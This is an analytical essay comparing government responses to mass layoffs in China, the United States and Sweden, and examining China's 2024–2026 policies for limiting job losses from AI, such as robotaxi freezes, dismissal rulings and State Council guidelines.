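China's state enterprises had promised their urban workers an "iron rice bowl", a job for life with housing, healthcare and a pension. If regimes that promise work protect jobs first, China should have done so, and for a while it did. According to Hurst's *Xiagang* (the Chinese term for being laid off), northeastern cities were full of effectively bankrupt firms by the late 1980s. Perhaps millions of workers had already lost their jobs and incomes, but officials concealed it because the word "unemployed" was politically toxic in a socialist state. On the central coast, richer local governments supported struggling firms and largely prevented layoffs.

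The leadership then reversed course at the Communist Party's congress in September 1997, where General Secretary Jiang Zemin called for "cutting workers to increase efficiency". Firms received quotas for the percentage of staff to lay off, and some had to dismiss people they needed. The government also gave local officials wide freedom to sell, restructure or close smaller enterprises. Hurst followed one machine tool plant in Hubei province whose workers had to pay to keep their shares in the privatized company while their jobs were at risk. By 2011 the plant was a commercial success with 40% of its 1996 workforce.

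The total number of layoffs is uncertain. Hurst puts it at 30 million or more by the end of 1998, including many people who had lost their jobs years earlier but had not been counted. China Labour Bulletin's *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers* also gives about 30 million, or 60% of the state workforce, but spreads the losses over roughly seven years from 1998. Official unemployment never rose nearly as much, because the government allowed only some jobless people to register as unemployed.

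To support the laid-off workers, the state set up three successive layers of help:

- Reemployment centers paid a basic living allowance for up to three years, along with the worker's pension, medical and unemployment insurance contributions.
- Workers who still had no job could then claim unemployment insurance for up to two years.
- After that, they could apply for the minimum livelihood guarantee, a means-tested payment for poor households.

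According to China Daily's *Promoting Re-employment* (2004), which reproduces a government white paper, the centers' allowance was slightly higher than local unemployment insurance. Local government, the enterprise and social insurance funds generally paid a third each. This spread the cost but left workers dependent on contributions from the places and firms in the most trouble.

According to the white paper, about 24 million people registered at the centers between 1998 and 2003, and nearly 19 million of them found new jobs. But Xie (2003), writing for the State Council's own research center, reports that the reemployment rate fell from 42% in 1999 to 36% in 2000 and 30% in 2001, and that 4.1 million laid-off state workers were still without jobs at the end of 2002. The two accounts are compatible. If a group of workers had faced those three rates in successive years, about 74% would have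 found work by the end, even though the chance of finding it fell each year.

Many of the new jobs were also poor replacements. In one trade union survey, nearly half of the reemployed worked for themselves, and 59% of those hired by an employer had only temporary work. Only about one in five of the reemployed, then, had a lasting job with an employer.

State workers could threaten the regime more than English farm laborers could threaten Parliament. They lived in cities, often in housing that belonged to their factory, and the party ruled in the name of their class. Many protested. In the spring of 2002, tens of thousands demonstrated in the northeastern cities of Liaoyang and Daqing, and courts later imprisoned two of the Liaoyang leaders for subversion. But the protests did not become a national movement. Ching Kwan Lee, in *Against the Law* (2007), describes the workers' activism as "cellular",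 with each group making demands of its own factory and local officials. *Review of the book The Chinese Worker After Socialism*, which discusses Hurst's longer study, stresses that the timing and number of layoffs, the local state's response and the pattern of protest varied by region. Workers in different cities therefore had different grievances at different times.

Several things helped the regime survive breaking its promise of guaranteed jobs. Small allowances delayed the worst hardship for years, and local managers and officials took much of the blame. Most importantly, the rest of the economy was growing quickly. China Labour Bulletin reports that the number of private enterprises tripled from 440,000 in 1996 to 1.32 million in 2001. Laid-off machinists might end up selling vegetables, but their children could find work. In effect, the party replaced its old promise with one of growth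 and a minimal safety net.

By the end of 2004, only 1.53 million state workers were still officially counted as laid off, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué on Labor and Social Security in 2004*. Hurst dates the real end of the layoffs to 2008, when state firms had few workers left to cut and the government responded to the global financial crisis by pouring credit and investment into them.

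### Coal, steel and the city of Wuhai

China's next large cuts in state industry were more cautious. In February 2016 Yin Weimin, the labor minister, said that reducing excess capacity would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs in coal and 500,000 in steel. The central government committed 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) to support displaced workers. *China on AI Job Loss*, an article by Stephen G. in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the central government expected local governments to contribute similar sums. The central money comes to about 56,000 yuan per worker if divided equally among coal and steel workers, or about 77,000 if divided among coal workers alone.

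Stephen G. uses Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, to show how the policy worked. State-owned mining companies used central funds to pay for early retirement, severance and overdue wages. The city government attracted new businesses, including producers of coke and industrial chemicals, and by 2020 the chemical industry employed more people there than coal mining. There were no reports of workers petitioning the authorities, a common form of complaint in China.

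Wuhai is a single city and may well be a favorable example. The lack of recorded petitions is also weak evidence of contentment, because Chinese officials have good reason not to report petitions. The cuts went less smoothly elsewhere. Reuters reported in March 2016 that thousands of miners in the northeastern city of Shuangyashan had protested over unpaid wages after the provincial governor said their company owed them nothing. The governor then admitted that this was wrong.

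Still, the same party handled the two rounds of job loss differently. In the 1990s it gave firms layoff quotas and made firms and local governments find much of the money to support laid-off workers. In 2016 it provided central government money up front, and it had far fewer workers to support in a much richer economy. Stephen G. doubts that it could do the same for people displaced by AI, because many local governments are now heavily in debt and some have trouble paying their own staff.

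Paying firms to keep or hire workers might not help for long either. Stephen G. cites 2023 research that found that subsidized Chinese firms employed more people when they received the money, but that the gains reversed a year later.

### The United States and Sweden

American manufacturing workers could vote, and before most of the job losses came, Congress had promised to compensate them. It created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted support for lower tariffs, and loosened the eligibility rules in 1974. Groups of workers could petition the Department of Labor to certify that imports had contributed importantly to their layoffs, but people who had lost their jobs to machines generally did not qualify. Those who qualified could get retraining, and extended income support while they trained.

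The program's biggest test was competition from China. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the United States lost between 2 and 2.4 million jobs to it from 1999 to 2011. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) had already shown how unevenly the damage fell, by comparing 722 local labor markets according to how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. To separate China's growing strength from changes in American demand, it used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. It attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

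Autor, Dorn and Hanson also found that for every $1,000 of additional imports per worker, government transfers rose by about $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for about 23 cents of this. Disability insurance payments rose by more than $8, over 30 times as much, and spending on healthcare and retirement benefits rose too. The United States compensated workers mostly through programs meant for the sick and the old, which tend to take people out of work permanently.

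Trade Adjustment Assistance seems to have fallen short more by reaching too few people than by failing those it reached. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used the more or less random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient government investigators to estimate the program's effect. Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers whose petitions failed, but the annual gain had faded to nothing by the end of that period. An earlier evaluation for the Department of Labor found that participants earned less than comparable workers over the first four years, partly because they spent time in training instead of working.

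The places that lost factories did not recover as economists had expected. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after Chinese competition had stopped growing. The government's authority to certify new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in July 2022. Washington had by then turned to tariffs to protect jobs, but those of 2018 and 2019 had no measurable effect on employment in the industries they covered, according to *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024).

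Sweden depends more on trade than the United States does and has also lost many industrial jobs. In the 1950s, its trade unions took the unusual position of protecting workers' incomes and prospects rather than their particular jobs. The union economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner argued for letting weak firms close as long as the state helped their workers move to stronger ones.

Since 1974, much of that help has come from job security councils, which employers and unions run jointly and employers fund through a small levy on their wage bills. A council usually steps in when a firm announces layoffs, often before anyone has left, and gives each worker an adviser who can help with job searches, retraining or starting a business. *Back to Work: Sweden* (OECD, 2015) found that about 85% of displaced Swedish workers had a new job within a year, one of the highest rates among rich countries.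 Sweden's strong labor market also contributed to this result. The councils served white-collar workers better than blue-collar workers, and people on temporary contracts often got no help from them.

Sweden did not always follow its own principle. It nationalized most of its failing shipyards in 1977 and spent heavily to keep them open, but closed the last large civilian yards in the 1980s. The shipyard workers, who were concentrated in a few towns and strongly unionized, won several years of protection that scattered workers probably would not have gotten.

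### What best predicts the response?

| Case | Who lost work | What they could threaten | What the state did, and the cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1811–1832 | Textile workers, then farm laborers | Machines and farm property | Troops, executions and transportation; about £120,000 of damage in the Swing riots | Order returned; laborers remained without a vote |
| China, from 1997 | About 30 million state-enterprise workers | Unrest in industrial cities | Ordered layoffs, then gave time-limited allowances with shared funding; imprisoned some protest leaders | The regime survived and built a thinner, broader welfare system |
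| China, 2016–2020 | About 1.3 million coal workers, plus steelworkers | Unrest in mining towns | Early retirement, severance and new local industry; 100 billion yuan from the center | Wuhai's workforce shifted toward chemicals; results elsewhere were mixed |
| United States, from the 1990s | About 2 million or more workers exposed to Chinese imports | Votes | A small adjustment program and much larger spending on disability, health and retirement | Employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019 |
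| Sweden, from the 1970s | Industrial and office workers | Votes and strikes | Job security councils funded by employers; costly support for shipyards | Most displaced workers found new jobs within a year |

Regime type only partly explains how governments treated laid-off workers. One-party China forced through mass layoffs in the 1990s but cushioned a smaller round 20 years later. Sweden and the United States were both established democracies, but Sweden gave laid-off workers far more help in finding work. Regime type better explains the use of force. England's unreformed Parliament and the Chinese Communist Party both punished protesters severely, while the two democracies did not need to because discontented workers could vote or bargain instead.

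Money does not explain the differences well either. The United States in 2000 was far richer than China but spent very little on the program it had designed for laid-off workers. Still, a shortage of money clearly limits what a government can do. Within China, it helps explain why rich coastal cities could hold off layoffs in the early 1990s while the northeast could not.

How well the affected workers could organize best fits the differences in how governments responded. Guilds persuaded rulers to ban machines, but farm laborers, who had no union, faced soldiers. Swedish unions helped design the system that supported their members. In the United States, where unions were shrinking, factory workers had to apply to the government for help one group at a time. Chinese state workers were not allowed independent unions, but they were concentrated in cities and could have become dangerous, so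 the government paid them before they could organize.

This explanation has its own problems. The Luddites were organized well enough to keep their secrets, but the state hanged them anyway because it had troops to spare and wanted the machines. Any explanation therefore has to include Frey's argument. Organized workers get concessions when rulers find them hard to defeat, and fewer when rulers think national power depends on the technology. It is also easy to conclude in hindsight that a group that won concessions must have been well organized. Five cases, even well-documented ones, are too few to separate the effects of regime type, money, organization and the value of the technology, especially when all four differ at once.

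There is somewhat better evidence that how each episode ended depended on whether there was other work nearby. In English parishes close to factory towns, the link between machines and riots was much weaker. China had a booming private sector, and Wuhai found a new industry. The American towns that lost their factories mostly did not find new industries, and they were still suffering a decade later even though the national economy had grown.

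### How AI may differ

Layoffs attributed to AI have so far been slow compared with earlier waves of job loss. Between 1998 and 2003, 24 million Chinese workers registered at reemployment centers, an average of about 330,000 a month. Goldman Sachs counts an average of 5,000 American layoffs a month that companies blamed on AI. The Chinese rate was more than 60 times higher, a gap much larger than the difference in size between the two workforces. If Goldman's forecast of 15 million displaced American workers came true over ten years, the rate would be 125,000 a month.

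Earlier governments often had time to adjust to job losses. The threshing machine was 44 years old when the Swing riots began, and China spread its coal cuts over five years. AI can spread faster because companies across the world can adopt the same software in the same month, whereas someone had to build each threshing machine and transport it to a farm. Caprettini and Voth conclude that rapid, regionally concentrated job losses can quickly lead to violence. Job losses from AI may be rapid but less concentrated, since office workers live in many different places. Even if as many of them lost their jobs as in a mining region, there could be too few in any one town for a large protest.

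The more serious difference may be how many industries AI could affect at once. Each of the successful adjustments relied on another sector that needed workers, such as the mills of Lancashire or the chemical plants of Wuhai. Stephen G. points out that it is unclear which industries would hire displaced workers if AI disrupted many of them together. Retraining helps an individual compete for a job, but it cannot make up for a general shortage of jobs. In such a shortage, a government would have to choose between paying people indefinitely and protecting or creating work for them.

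AI also affects different workers than earlier waves of job loss did. Farm laborers, coal miners and American factory workers mostly had little formal education, and governments could hope to train them for more skilled work. In 2020, Caprettini and Voth contrasted the threshing machine with newer technologies that often increased demand for highly skilled workers. That contrast may no longer hold, because current AI writes software and does research. In the United States, the losses have so far been mostly in office work. In China, Stephen G. expects low-wage service and gig workers to be the most vulnerable, as robots and driverless vehicles take over deliveries and taxi rides.

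Educated workers tend to vote more, and many know how to run a campaign or bring a lawsuit. But few designers or programmers belong to a union, and many work for small firms or for themselves. If earlier cases are any guide, the help they get will depend on whether they can organize as well as Swedish shipbuilders did, which is unknown.

China's reemployment centers, Trade Adjustment Assistance and the Swedish councils all responded to layoffs. When a company uses AI to avoid hiring, there is no closure to petition about and no list of dismissed workers to register, so a government that copied any of these earlier programs would miss graduates who never got a first job.

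## Why does China push AI adoption and yet restrain the replacement of workers?

China's government wants companies to use AI in almost every industry, but it doesn't want them to dismiss workers because of it. Both aims come from the Communist Party's promise to provide growth and jobs. The working-age population is shrinking, consumers are spending little and the property market has been in crisis for years, so officials are counting on AI to keep the economy growing. But the Party also treats a surge in unemployment as a threat to social stability. Since 2024 the authorities have promoted AI nationally while intervening when it threatened the jobs of particular groups.

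### The targets for AI and for jobs

China's main policy for spreading AI is AI Plus, which the State Council (国务院, 2025), the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The targets for take-up of smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and similar applications are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

*The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes these as targets for AI adoption across key sectors, but the Chinese wording is looser. A shop assistant who buys a phone with built-in AI would presumably count toward the 70%, even if the job hasn't changed. China could therefore meet both targets without replacing many workers.

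Humanoid robots are more likely to take over somebody's work. *“人工智能+”行动全面实施 智能经济打开增长新空间* (2026), an article in the state-run Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), reports that two government agencies launched a program in June 2026 to make it possible to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand by the end of the year. Some already work in textile, car and electronics factories. In early October the party leadership and the State Council ordered officials to implement AI Plus in full, including humanoid robots. *中办、国办：全面实施“人工智能+”行动，推动人工智能全方位赋能千行百业* (2026), from the business news service Yicai (第一财经), records a similar order on October 21. Two days later the State Council published guidelines on limiting AI's damage to employment.

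Official figures on AI adoption are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) puts adoption above 80% in "key industries", but its *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Neither article defines adoption, so a factory that uses AI to spot defects on one production line may count as much as one that has automated most of its work.

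The government's employment goals for 2026 are an urban unemployment rate of around 5.5% and more than 12 million new urban jobs. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) gives a rate of 5.1% for October and an average of 5.2% for the first ten months, the same as a year earlier. Both rates are below the target, so by its own measure the government is keeping its promise on unemployment.

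Unemployment is much higher among young people. In October 2026, it was 17.2% among people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% among those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% among those aged 30 to 59, according to official figures in *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), a bulletin from the technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体).

The youth unemployment rate excludes students and usually climbs in summer, when graduates start looking for work. Cheng (2026), in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, reported a new peak for August. The rate then fell by 0.9 points to 18.0% in September, according to *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (中新网, 2026), a China News Service report. August's rate was therefore 18.9%, equal to the previous record, set in August 2025, under the method that officials adopted after suspending the figures in 2023. A statistics official blamed the graduation season and pointed out that the summer rise was smaller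 than the year before. But since a smaller rise led to the same peak, unemployment before the graduates arrived must have been higher than a year earlier.

None of these figures measures how many people AI has put out of work. Scanlon also attributes youth unemployment to weak private hiring and the property slump. The urban unemployment rate may also miss some displaced workers, because a factory worker who loses a job to a robot and starts delivering meals would normally still count as employed, though probably with less security. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* cites a projection that 320 million people, nearly half the workforce, would be in flexible employment in 2026.

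### Robotaxis in Wuhan

The two aims first clashed openly in Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu was running its largest trial of driverless taxis. In mid-2024, taxi drivers petitioned the city to restrict the service, Apollo Go, and the dispute spread across social media. In a signed statement quoted by Fortune (2024), a local taxi company complained that the technology "makes the lower class hungry" and called for tighter limits on where the cars could operate. Regulators then stopped approving new vehicles and expansion into more cities for several months. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), they did this to calm the public and resumed approvals in early 2025.

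This is the clearest case so far of Chinese workers slowing down a technology that threatened them. The concession was small, though, because the freeze covered only new vehicles, and the cars already in Wuhan could go on competing with the drivers. Baidu may not have been in a great hurry to add more anyway, since analysts at JPMorgan Chase considered the service's pricing commercially unviable.

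A second freeze, in 2026, followed a technical failure. On March 31 more than a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped at once in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Fortune (2026) reports that a few weeks later the central government suspended all new autonomous-driving permits, so operators could not expand their fleets, start tests or enter new cities. Permits were available again by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). The Star lists public anger about AI and jobs among the government's concerns in 2026 as well, so it is hard to tell how much of the second freeze was about safety.

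Officials may also restrain companies without announcing it. Someone in the industry told Scanlon that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. This claim comes from one unnamed person, but informal pressure would leave few public records. Such pressure would also be consistent with how the government has treated delivery work before. Stephen G. recounts that a magazine investigation in 2020 caused an outcry over the conditions of delivery riders, who had to break traffic rules to meet the tight deadlines set by their apps. In 2021 regulators told the platforms to loosen the deadlines and keep riders' earnings above the minimum wage.

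### Can a company dismiss someone because of AI?

China's Labor Contract Law lets an employer end a contract after a "material change" in the objective circumstances. Several companies that replaced staff with AI have argued that the technology is such a change, and lost.

In the best-known case, a Beijing company automated its collection of map data, closed the department responsible and dismissed one of the collectors. Stephen G. reports that the company had to pay the worker 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). The arbitrator reasoned that a material change must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, like a natural disaster or a new government policy, and that adopting AI was the company's own decision.

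This was an arbitration, as Stephen G. and 虎嗅网's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a legal commentary on the business site Huxiu, both report. Beijing's labor bureau publicized it as a "model case" in December 2025. Scanlon mistakenly calls it a court ruling, and his comparison of model cases to the American doctrine of precedent seems too strong. A Beijing lawyer cited by Stephen G. expects arbitrators in the city to use the case as a reference and thinks it could influence other provinces.

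Courts have also ruled that companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them with AI, Caixin reported on April 30, 2026. Huxiu describes two of these cases, which reached appeal courts in Hangzhou and Guangzhou. The Hangzhou worker supervised quality checks on AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. The company offered the supervisor an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan, then dismissed the supervisor when they could not agree. It admitted only in arbitration that the real reason was that AI could now do all the checking. The court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan.

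The Guangzhou company had dismissed a graphic designer after introducing AI drawing software. The court pointed out that the company still had positions for another kind of designer, had provided no training in working with AI and had negotiated only about severance pay. Huxiu reads the cases as requiring an employer to prove that the job has permanently disappeared, that it has tried retraining and transfers, and that its offer to the worker was reasonable.

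These restrictions are real, but a determined company can afford them. The Hangzhou award was a little over ten months of the supervisor's old salary. If the AI did the whole job and cost little to run, the company would recover the money within a year. The supervisor looked for a comparable job for more than a year without finding one.

Companies can also avoid the question of whether AI replaced a worker. Courts examine the reason an employer gives for a dismissal, so if it cites poor performance or a reorganization, they mainly check whether it followed the correct procedure. Huxiu gives the example of a team of ten whose work three people can do with AI. The job still exists, so none of the seven who leave can easily show that AI replaced them. The rule therefore penalizes employers who are honest about automation. Some companies let short-term contracts run out instead of dismissing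 anyone. Many dismissed workers never file a claim, partly because they fear that an arbitration record will put off future employers.

The rulings don't help graduates who never get hired, and strict dismissal rules might even make employers more cautious about taking them on.

### From monitoring to guidelines

Officials were concerned about AI and jobs well before these rulings. Zhou (2024), in *Steps taken for evolving job market*, reports that the party and State Council issued guidelines in September 2024 instructing officials to respond to AI's effect on employment. AI Plus itself included an instruction to assess employment risks and direct innovation toward uses that create jobs.

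In June 2026 the State Council issued an employment plan through 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026). Its stated bottom line is to avoid the risk of large-scale unemployment. The Next Web notes that officials are to research an early-warning mechanism and a system for monitoring how AI creates and destroys jobs. Bloomberg reported that officials intended to use data on industrial electricity use, social insurance and mobile payments, but the plan mentions only a better monitoring network and more data-sharing.

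Much of the plan lists things that officials will "research" or "explore". Unlike its predecessor, it has no target for new urban jobs over the five years. The numbers for helping people look for work are firmer. The plan provides for 10 million subsidized training places a year, and a separate plan published in July aims to help 25 million unemployed city workers find new jobs by 2030. Governments can control how many people they train more easily than how many jobs an economy with AI will have.

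The guidelines of October 23 are the most detailed policy so far. Most of their 18 tasks concern creating AI jobs, training people and improving employment services. The measures for limiting job losses take up only a few paragraphs of the full Chinese text, which the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reproduces in *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026).

| Measure | What the State Council wants | What it leaves open |
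|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Officials assess the effect on jobs when they review market-access projects that could cause large losses | What counts as large, how to measure it, and whether a bad result can stop a project |
| Caution in labor-intensive industries | Careful control over the scope, intensity and pace of AI use, with priority for dangerous or understaffed jobs | Which industries, and who sets the pace |
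| Unemployment buffer period | Companies warn affected workers before large-scale adoption and help them move to other work | How long it lasts, and what workers receive during it |
| Help for displaced workers | Career advice, training and job placement, with full and prompt payment of unemployment insurance | How workers prove that AI displaced them |
| Contingency planning | Officials add AI to their existing plans for mass unemployment | How many job losses would trigger a response |

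The State Council encourages companies to "explore" an "unemployment buffer period", an interval between the arrival of AI and the loss of a job, but does not require one. A compulsory period would give workers time to look for another job while they still had an income, as the Swedish job security councils try to do.

The wording on risk assessment is the firmest because it is a direct instruction to officials. The assessment applies to projects in the field of "market access", which seems to mean those that need official permission to enter a market. If so, it would suit robotaxis, whose operators need permits, much better than a company that buys software to answer customers' emails, since no official reviews such a purchase. For other projects, the text provides only for assessments "in light of actual conditions".

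None of this creates a legal duty for companies. Huxiu explains that the document ranks below laws and administrative regulations and has no penalties. It can still affect how officials spend money and how judges interpret existing law. Huxiu expects ministries and local governments to turn parts of it into enforceable rules within a year or two, and advises companies to start recording how their AI projects affect jobs. Much will depend on local officials. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) reports that the State Council has told them to implement the guidelines according to local conditions.

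The guidelines also set aside no new money for measures to help displaced workers, such as buffer periods and retraining, though they refer to state investment funds for AI companies and special loans for firms that keep or add staff. Existing unemployment insurance pays only people who have contributed, which excludes graduates who have never had a job.

A plan by the online retailer JD.com suggests that retraining by companies might lead to new jobs for only a few workers. In June 2026, JD said it would send 700,000 front-line workers in batches to vocational schools to learn robot maintenance and repair. Huxiu estimates that such work will provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 people trained, and few other companies could afford a similar program.

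The guidelines also rely on new occupations such as AI trainer, and on poorer regions taking up work such as labeling data for AI. Some of these jobs may not last. The Hangzhou supervisor, for example, lost a job of this kind to AI.

### What Chinese experts have proposed

Several Chinese proposals go much further than the guidelines. At the annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body in March 2025, Liu Qingfeng, a legislator and the founder of the AI company iFlytek, called for an insurance program for workers who lose their jobs to AI. He also suggested a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs and a monitoring system that would require heavy users of AI to report how many jobs they had replaced. The buffer period and monitoring system in the 2026 documents resemble weaker versions of these ideas, without the fixed length or compulsory reporting. The State Council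 did not adopt the insurance program, which would have required funding.

Lü Guoquan, chief of staff of the official trade union federation, proposed more direct limits at the same meetings. Citing practices in Spain, South Korea and Japan, Lü suggested that China could forbid companies to replace more than 30% of the workers in any one position. Lü also suggested requiring companies to spend part of their savings from automation on training and to pay an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. Stephen G. considers self-funding measures more realistic than ones that rely on government money. Such measures would reduce the profit from automation, however, and a company could get around the 30% limit by redefining its positions.

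The economist Cai Fang, one of China's best-known experts on labor, has changed emphasis over time. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (蔡昉, 2025), Cai argued that law and policy should guide developers not to innovate in order to replace workers, and that using less labor is only one way to raise productivity. By February 2026, according to Scanlon, Cai was predicting that AI would increasingly replace all human jobs. Cai wanted the state to spend more on welfare, consider a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) and subsidize jobs in fields such as the performing arts and physical bookshops, where productivity is low but people may still value human work.

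In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai also addresses a problem older than AI by calling for reform of the welfare system and of household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official place of residence. For rural migrants who work in cities, access to ordinary benefits may matter more than a special program for workers who lose jobs to AI.

Other experts are less alarmed. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes Wang Song of the Central Party School, who considers the "Engels' pause", the long stagnation of wages during Britain's industrialization, temporary. Wang blames it on how people organized production around the machines, and wants China to share the gains more widely. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government information center, warns against exaggerating the effect on employment but would regulate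 the replacement of workers when it doesn't benefit society. Officials could use that test in the new risk assessments, though they would have to decide what counts as a benefit.

Scanlon takes the discussion of basic income as a sign that Chinese officials now consider displacement a structural problem. That may be reading too much into the discussion. Cai is a prominent academic, and the guidelines that officials issued eight months later do not include basic income.

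### Is the need for legitimacy slowing AI down?

Scanlon argues that performance legitimacy limits how quickly China can adopt AI. Because the party fears collective action, local officials pay attention to complaints. As AI threatens more jobs, complaints will multiply, and the state will have to choose more often between protecting jobs and adopting AI. China may therefore be less capable of disruptive adoption than people in Washington assume. Scanlon leaves open whether adoption will slow.

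Scanlon cites as evidence of responsiveness field experiments in which local governments answered 36% of queries in China and 22% in the United States. But answering a query is easy for an official, and we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the same official would delay a profitable investment.

China's push for AI is easy to explain. Its workforce is shrinking, and it is competing with the United States for technological leadership. Frey argues from the case of 19th-century Britain that rulers stop protecting workers once they fear falling behind rival states. If that applied to China, we would expect little restraint.

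An aging workforce helps explain why the State Council wants to automate dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs first, but it cannot explain the caution about automating other jobs. Workers will retire gradually over decades, while unemployed young people need jobs now.

Ordinary labor law explains the dismissal cases better than legitimacy does. The arbitrator and the courts applied a general rule about who bears the risk of a business decision, and judges in a democracy with strict dismissal laws might well have decided the same way. Politics is easier to see in what followed, when Beijing's labor bureau chose one of the cases as a model and state media presented it as reassurance for workers.

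Adoption may also be slow in places for commercial reasons. Stephen G. cites a Chinese clothing manufacturer who left automated equipment idle because it cost too much to start up, and whose experienced workers made better clothes anyway. Where wages are low, a machine takes longer to pay for itself. It would be a mistake to attribute these idle machines to the party's fear of unrest.

Legitimacy best explains the timing of the restraint. The government began to intervene when overall unemployment was within its target and before anyone could measure large losses from AI. This fits the expectation that a regime that has promised work will steer technology before discontent spreads. In the 1990s, by contrast, the party ordered state enterprises to lay people off, which suggests that early protection is a choice rather than a fixed habit of the system. The robotaxi freeze fits the theory less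 well, because it came after drivers had complained. Taxi drivers are easy to identify and can organize, so an elected mayor might have given in to them too.

The restraint shows little sign yet of having slowed AI overall. Each robotaxi freeze lasted only months. China's AI industry grew by 40% in 2025, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $178 billion), and one robot maker shipped over 8,600 humanoids in the first half of 2026. But these figures don't measure how many workers have been replaced, and we don't know how fast companies would have automated without pressure. A stronger test of Scanlon's claim would be whether officials use the new assessments to reject or shrink a project that is safe, profitable and popular with its users because it would eliminate too many jobs.

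The government may have chosen restraint over compensation as much for lack of money as for legitimacy. Telling a company to be careful costs the treasury nothing, while the cost of paying or hiring displaced workers would fall largely on indebted local governments. Stephen G. writes that local civil servants used to be informally promised at least six months' wages a year, and eight if possible, but are now promised at least three, and six if possible. Some regions require state enterprises to reserve at least half of their new positions for recent graduates, and Helen Qiao, an economist at Bank of America, expects these firms to cushion the effect of AI on graduates. But state enterprises also owe back wages, and they would struggle to take in millions of people.

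The same local governments have to carry out the guidelines. They are responsible for protecting workers, but they also compete to attract business. Ching Kwan Lee identified this conflict in the enforcement of Chinese labor law long before AI. An official who turns away a robot factory to protect jobs in neighboring workshops also gives up the factory's investment and tax revenue.

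## What can an autocracy fall back on when it cannot deliver jobs?

A regime that promised work may survive when the work disappears, even if performance legitimacy is as unstable as Zhao believes. Robert Mugabe held power in Zimbabwe for 37 years despite several economic collapses, and Cuba's Communist Party survived the early 1990s, when the economy shrank by about a third. Economic failure does make autocrats less secure, but how much less depends on what else keeps them in power.

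### How dangerous is an economic crisis?

The threat a slump poses to a ruler is hard to measure because political unrest also causes slumps. *Economic Growth and Political Survival* (Burke 2011) addresses this problem by using changes in growth that began outside domestic politics, such as swings in world commodity prices and in trading partners' incomes. In data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001, one percentage point less growth raised an autocrat's chance of losing office in the following year by 1.2 points. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for democratic leaders was similar. Across all the countries, leaders changed in about one year in six. If the estimate is right, a five-point slowdown would add six points to an autocrat's risk of losing office. That is a large increase, but most autocrats would still be in office a year later.

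A ruling party can survive by dropping an unpopular leader, so the end of a regime is a stricter test than a leader's fall. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) studied more than 1,900 regimes, counting a regime as over when the rules for choosing and keeping leaders changed substantially. Between 1946 and 2013, when growth was ten percentage points lower, the odds of breakdown the next year were about 50% higher. Over the whole period since 1789, they were only about 16% higher. Slow growth was associated with more coups and popular uprisings, but not with more reforms led by the rulers. These figures combine democracies and autocracies, so they don't show which are more fragile.

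The dissertation *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown* finds that very high inflation and long slumps, in which output stays below its earlier level, destabilize regimes most. Short shocks do less damage, probably because discontent takes time to build. Among autocracies between 1875 and 2014, crises were much more dangerous for rulers without income from natural resources. But the danger has been much weaker since the 1960s, so famous older cases may exaggerate the current risk.

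In the models of rulers' choices, an autocrat who runs short of money might offer people rights instead. Djuve and Knutsen (2024), in *Economic crisis and regime transitions from within*, examined more than 2,000 regimes and found that crises lead rulers to change their own regimes, including through self-coups, in which leaders already in office seize extra powers. They found no systematic link between crises and changes toward democracy. They describe Zambia as one example of a democratic change. President Kenneth Kaunda's party, after 27 years in power, responded to economic crisis and widespread protest by allowing multi-party elections in 1991, which it lost.

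All of this research measures output, not employment, so its growth figures might never show a job crisis caused by AI. Burke suggests that slumps weaken leaders partly because the state has less money for its promises. Past crises are therefore a better guide to a country that loses both jobs and tax revenue than to one that loses jobs but taxes its AI industry successfully.

### Controlling information

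In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2018) argue that many recent autocrats survive less by terrorizing people than by convincing them that the government is competent. These rulers conceal repression, censor or co-opt the well-informed, and talk about results. Bad economic statistics are a particular problem for them.

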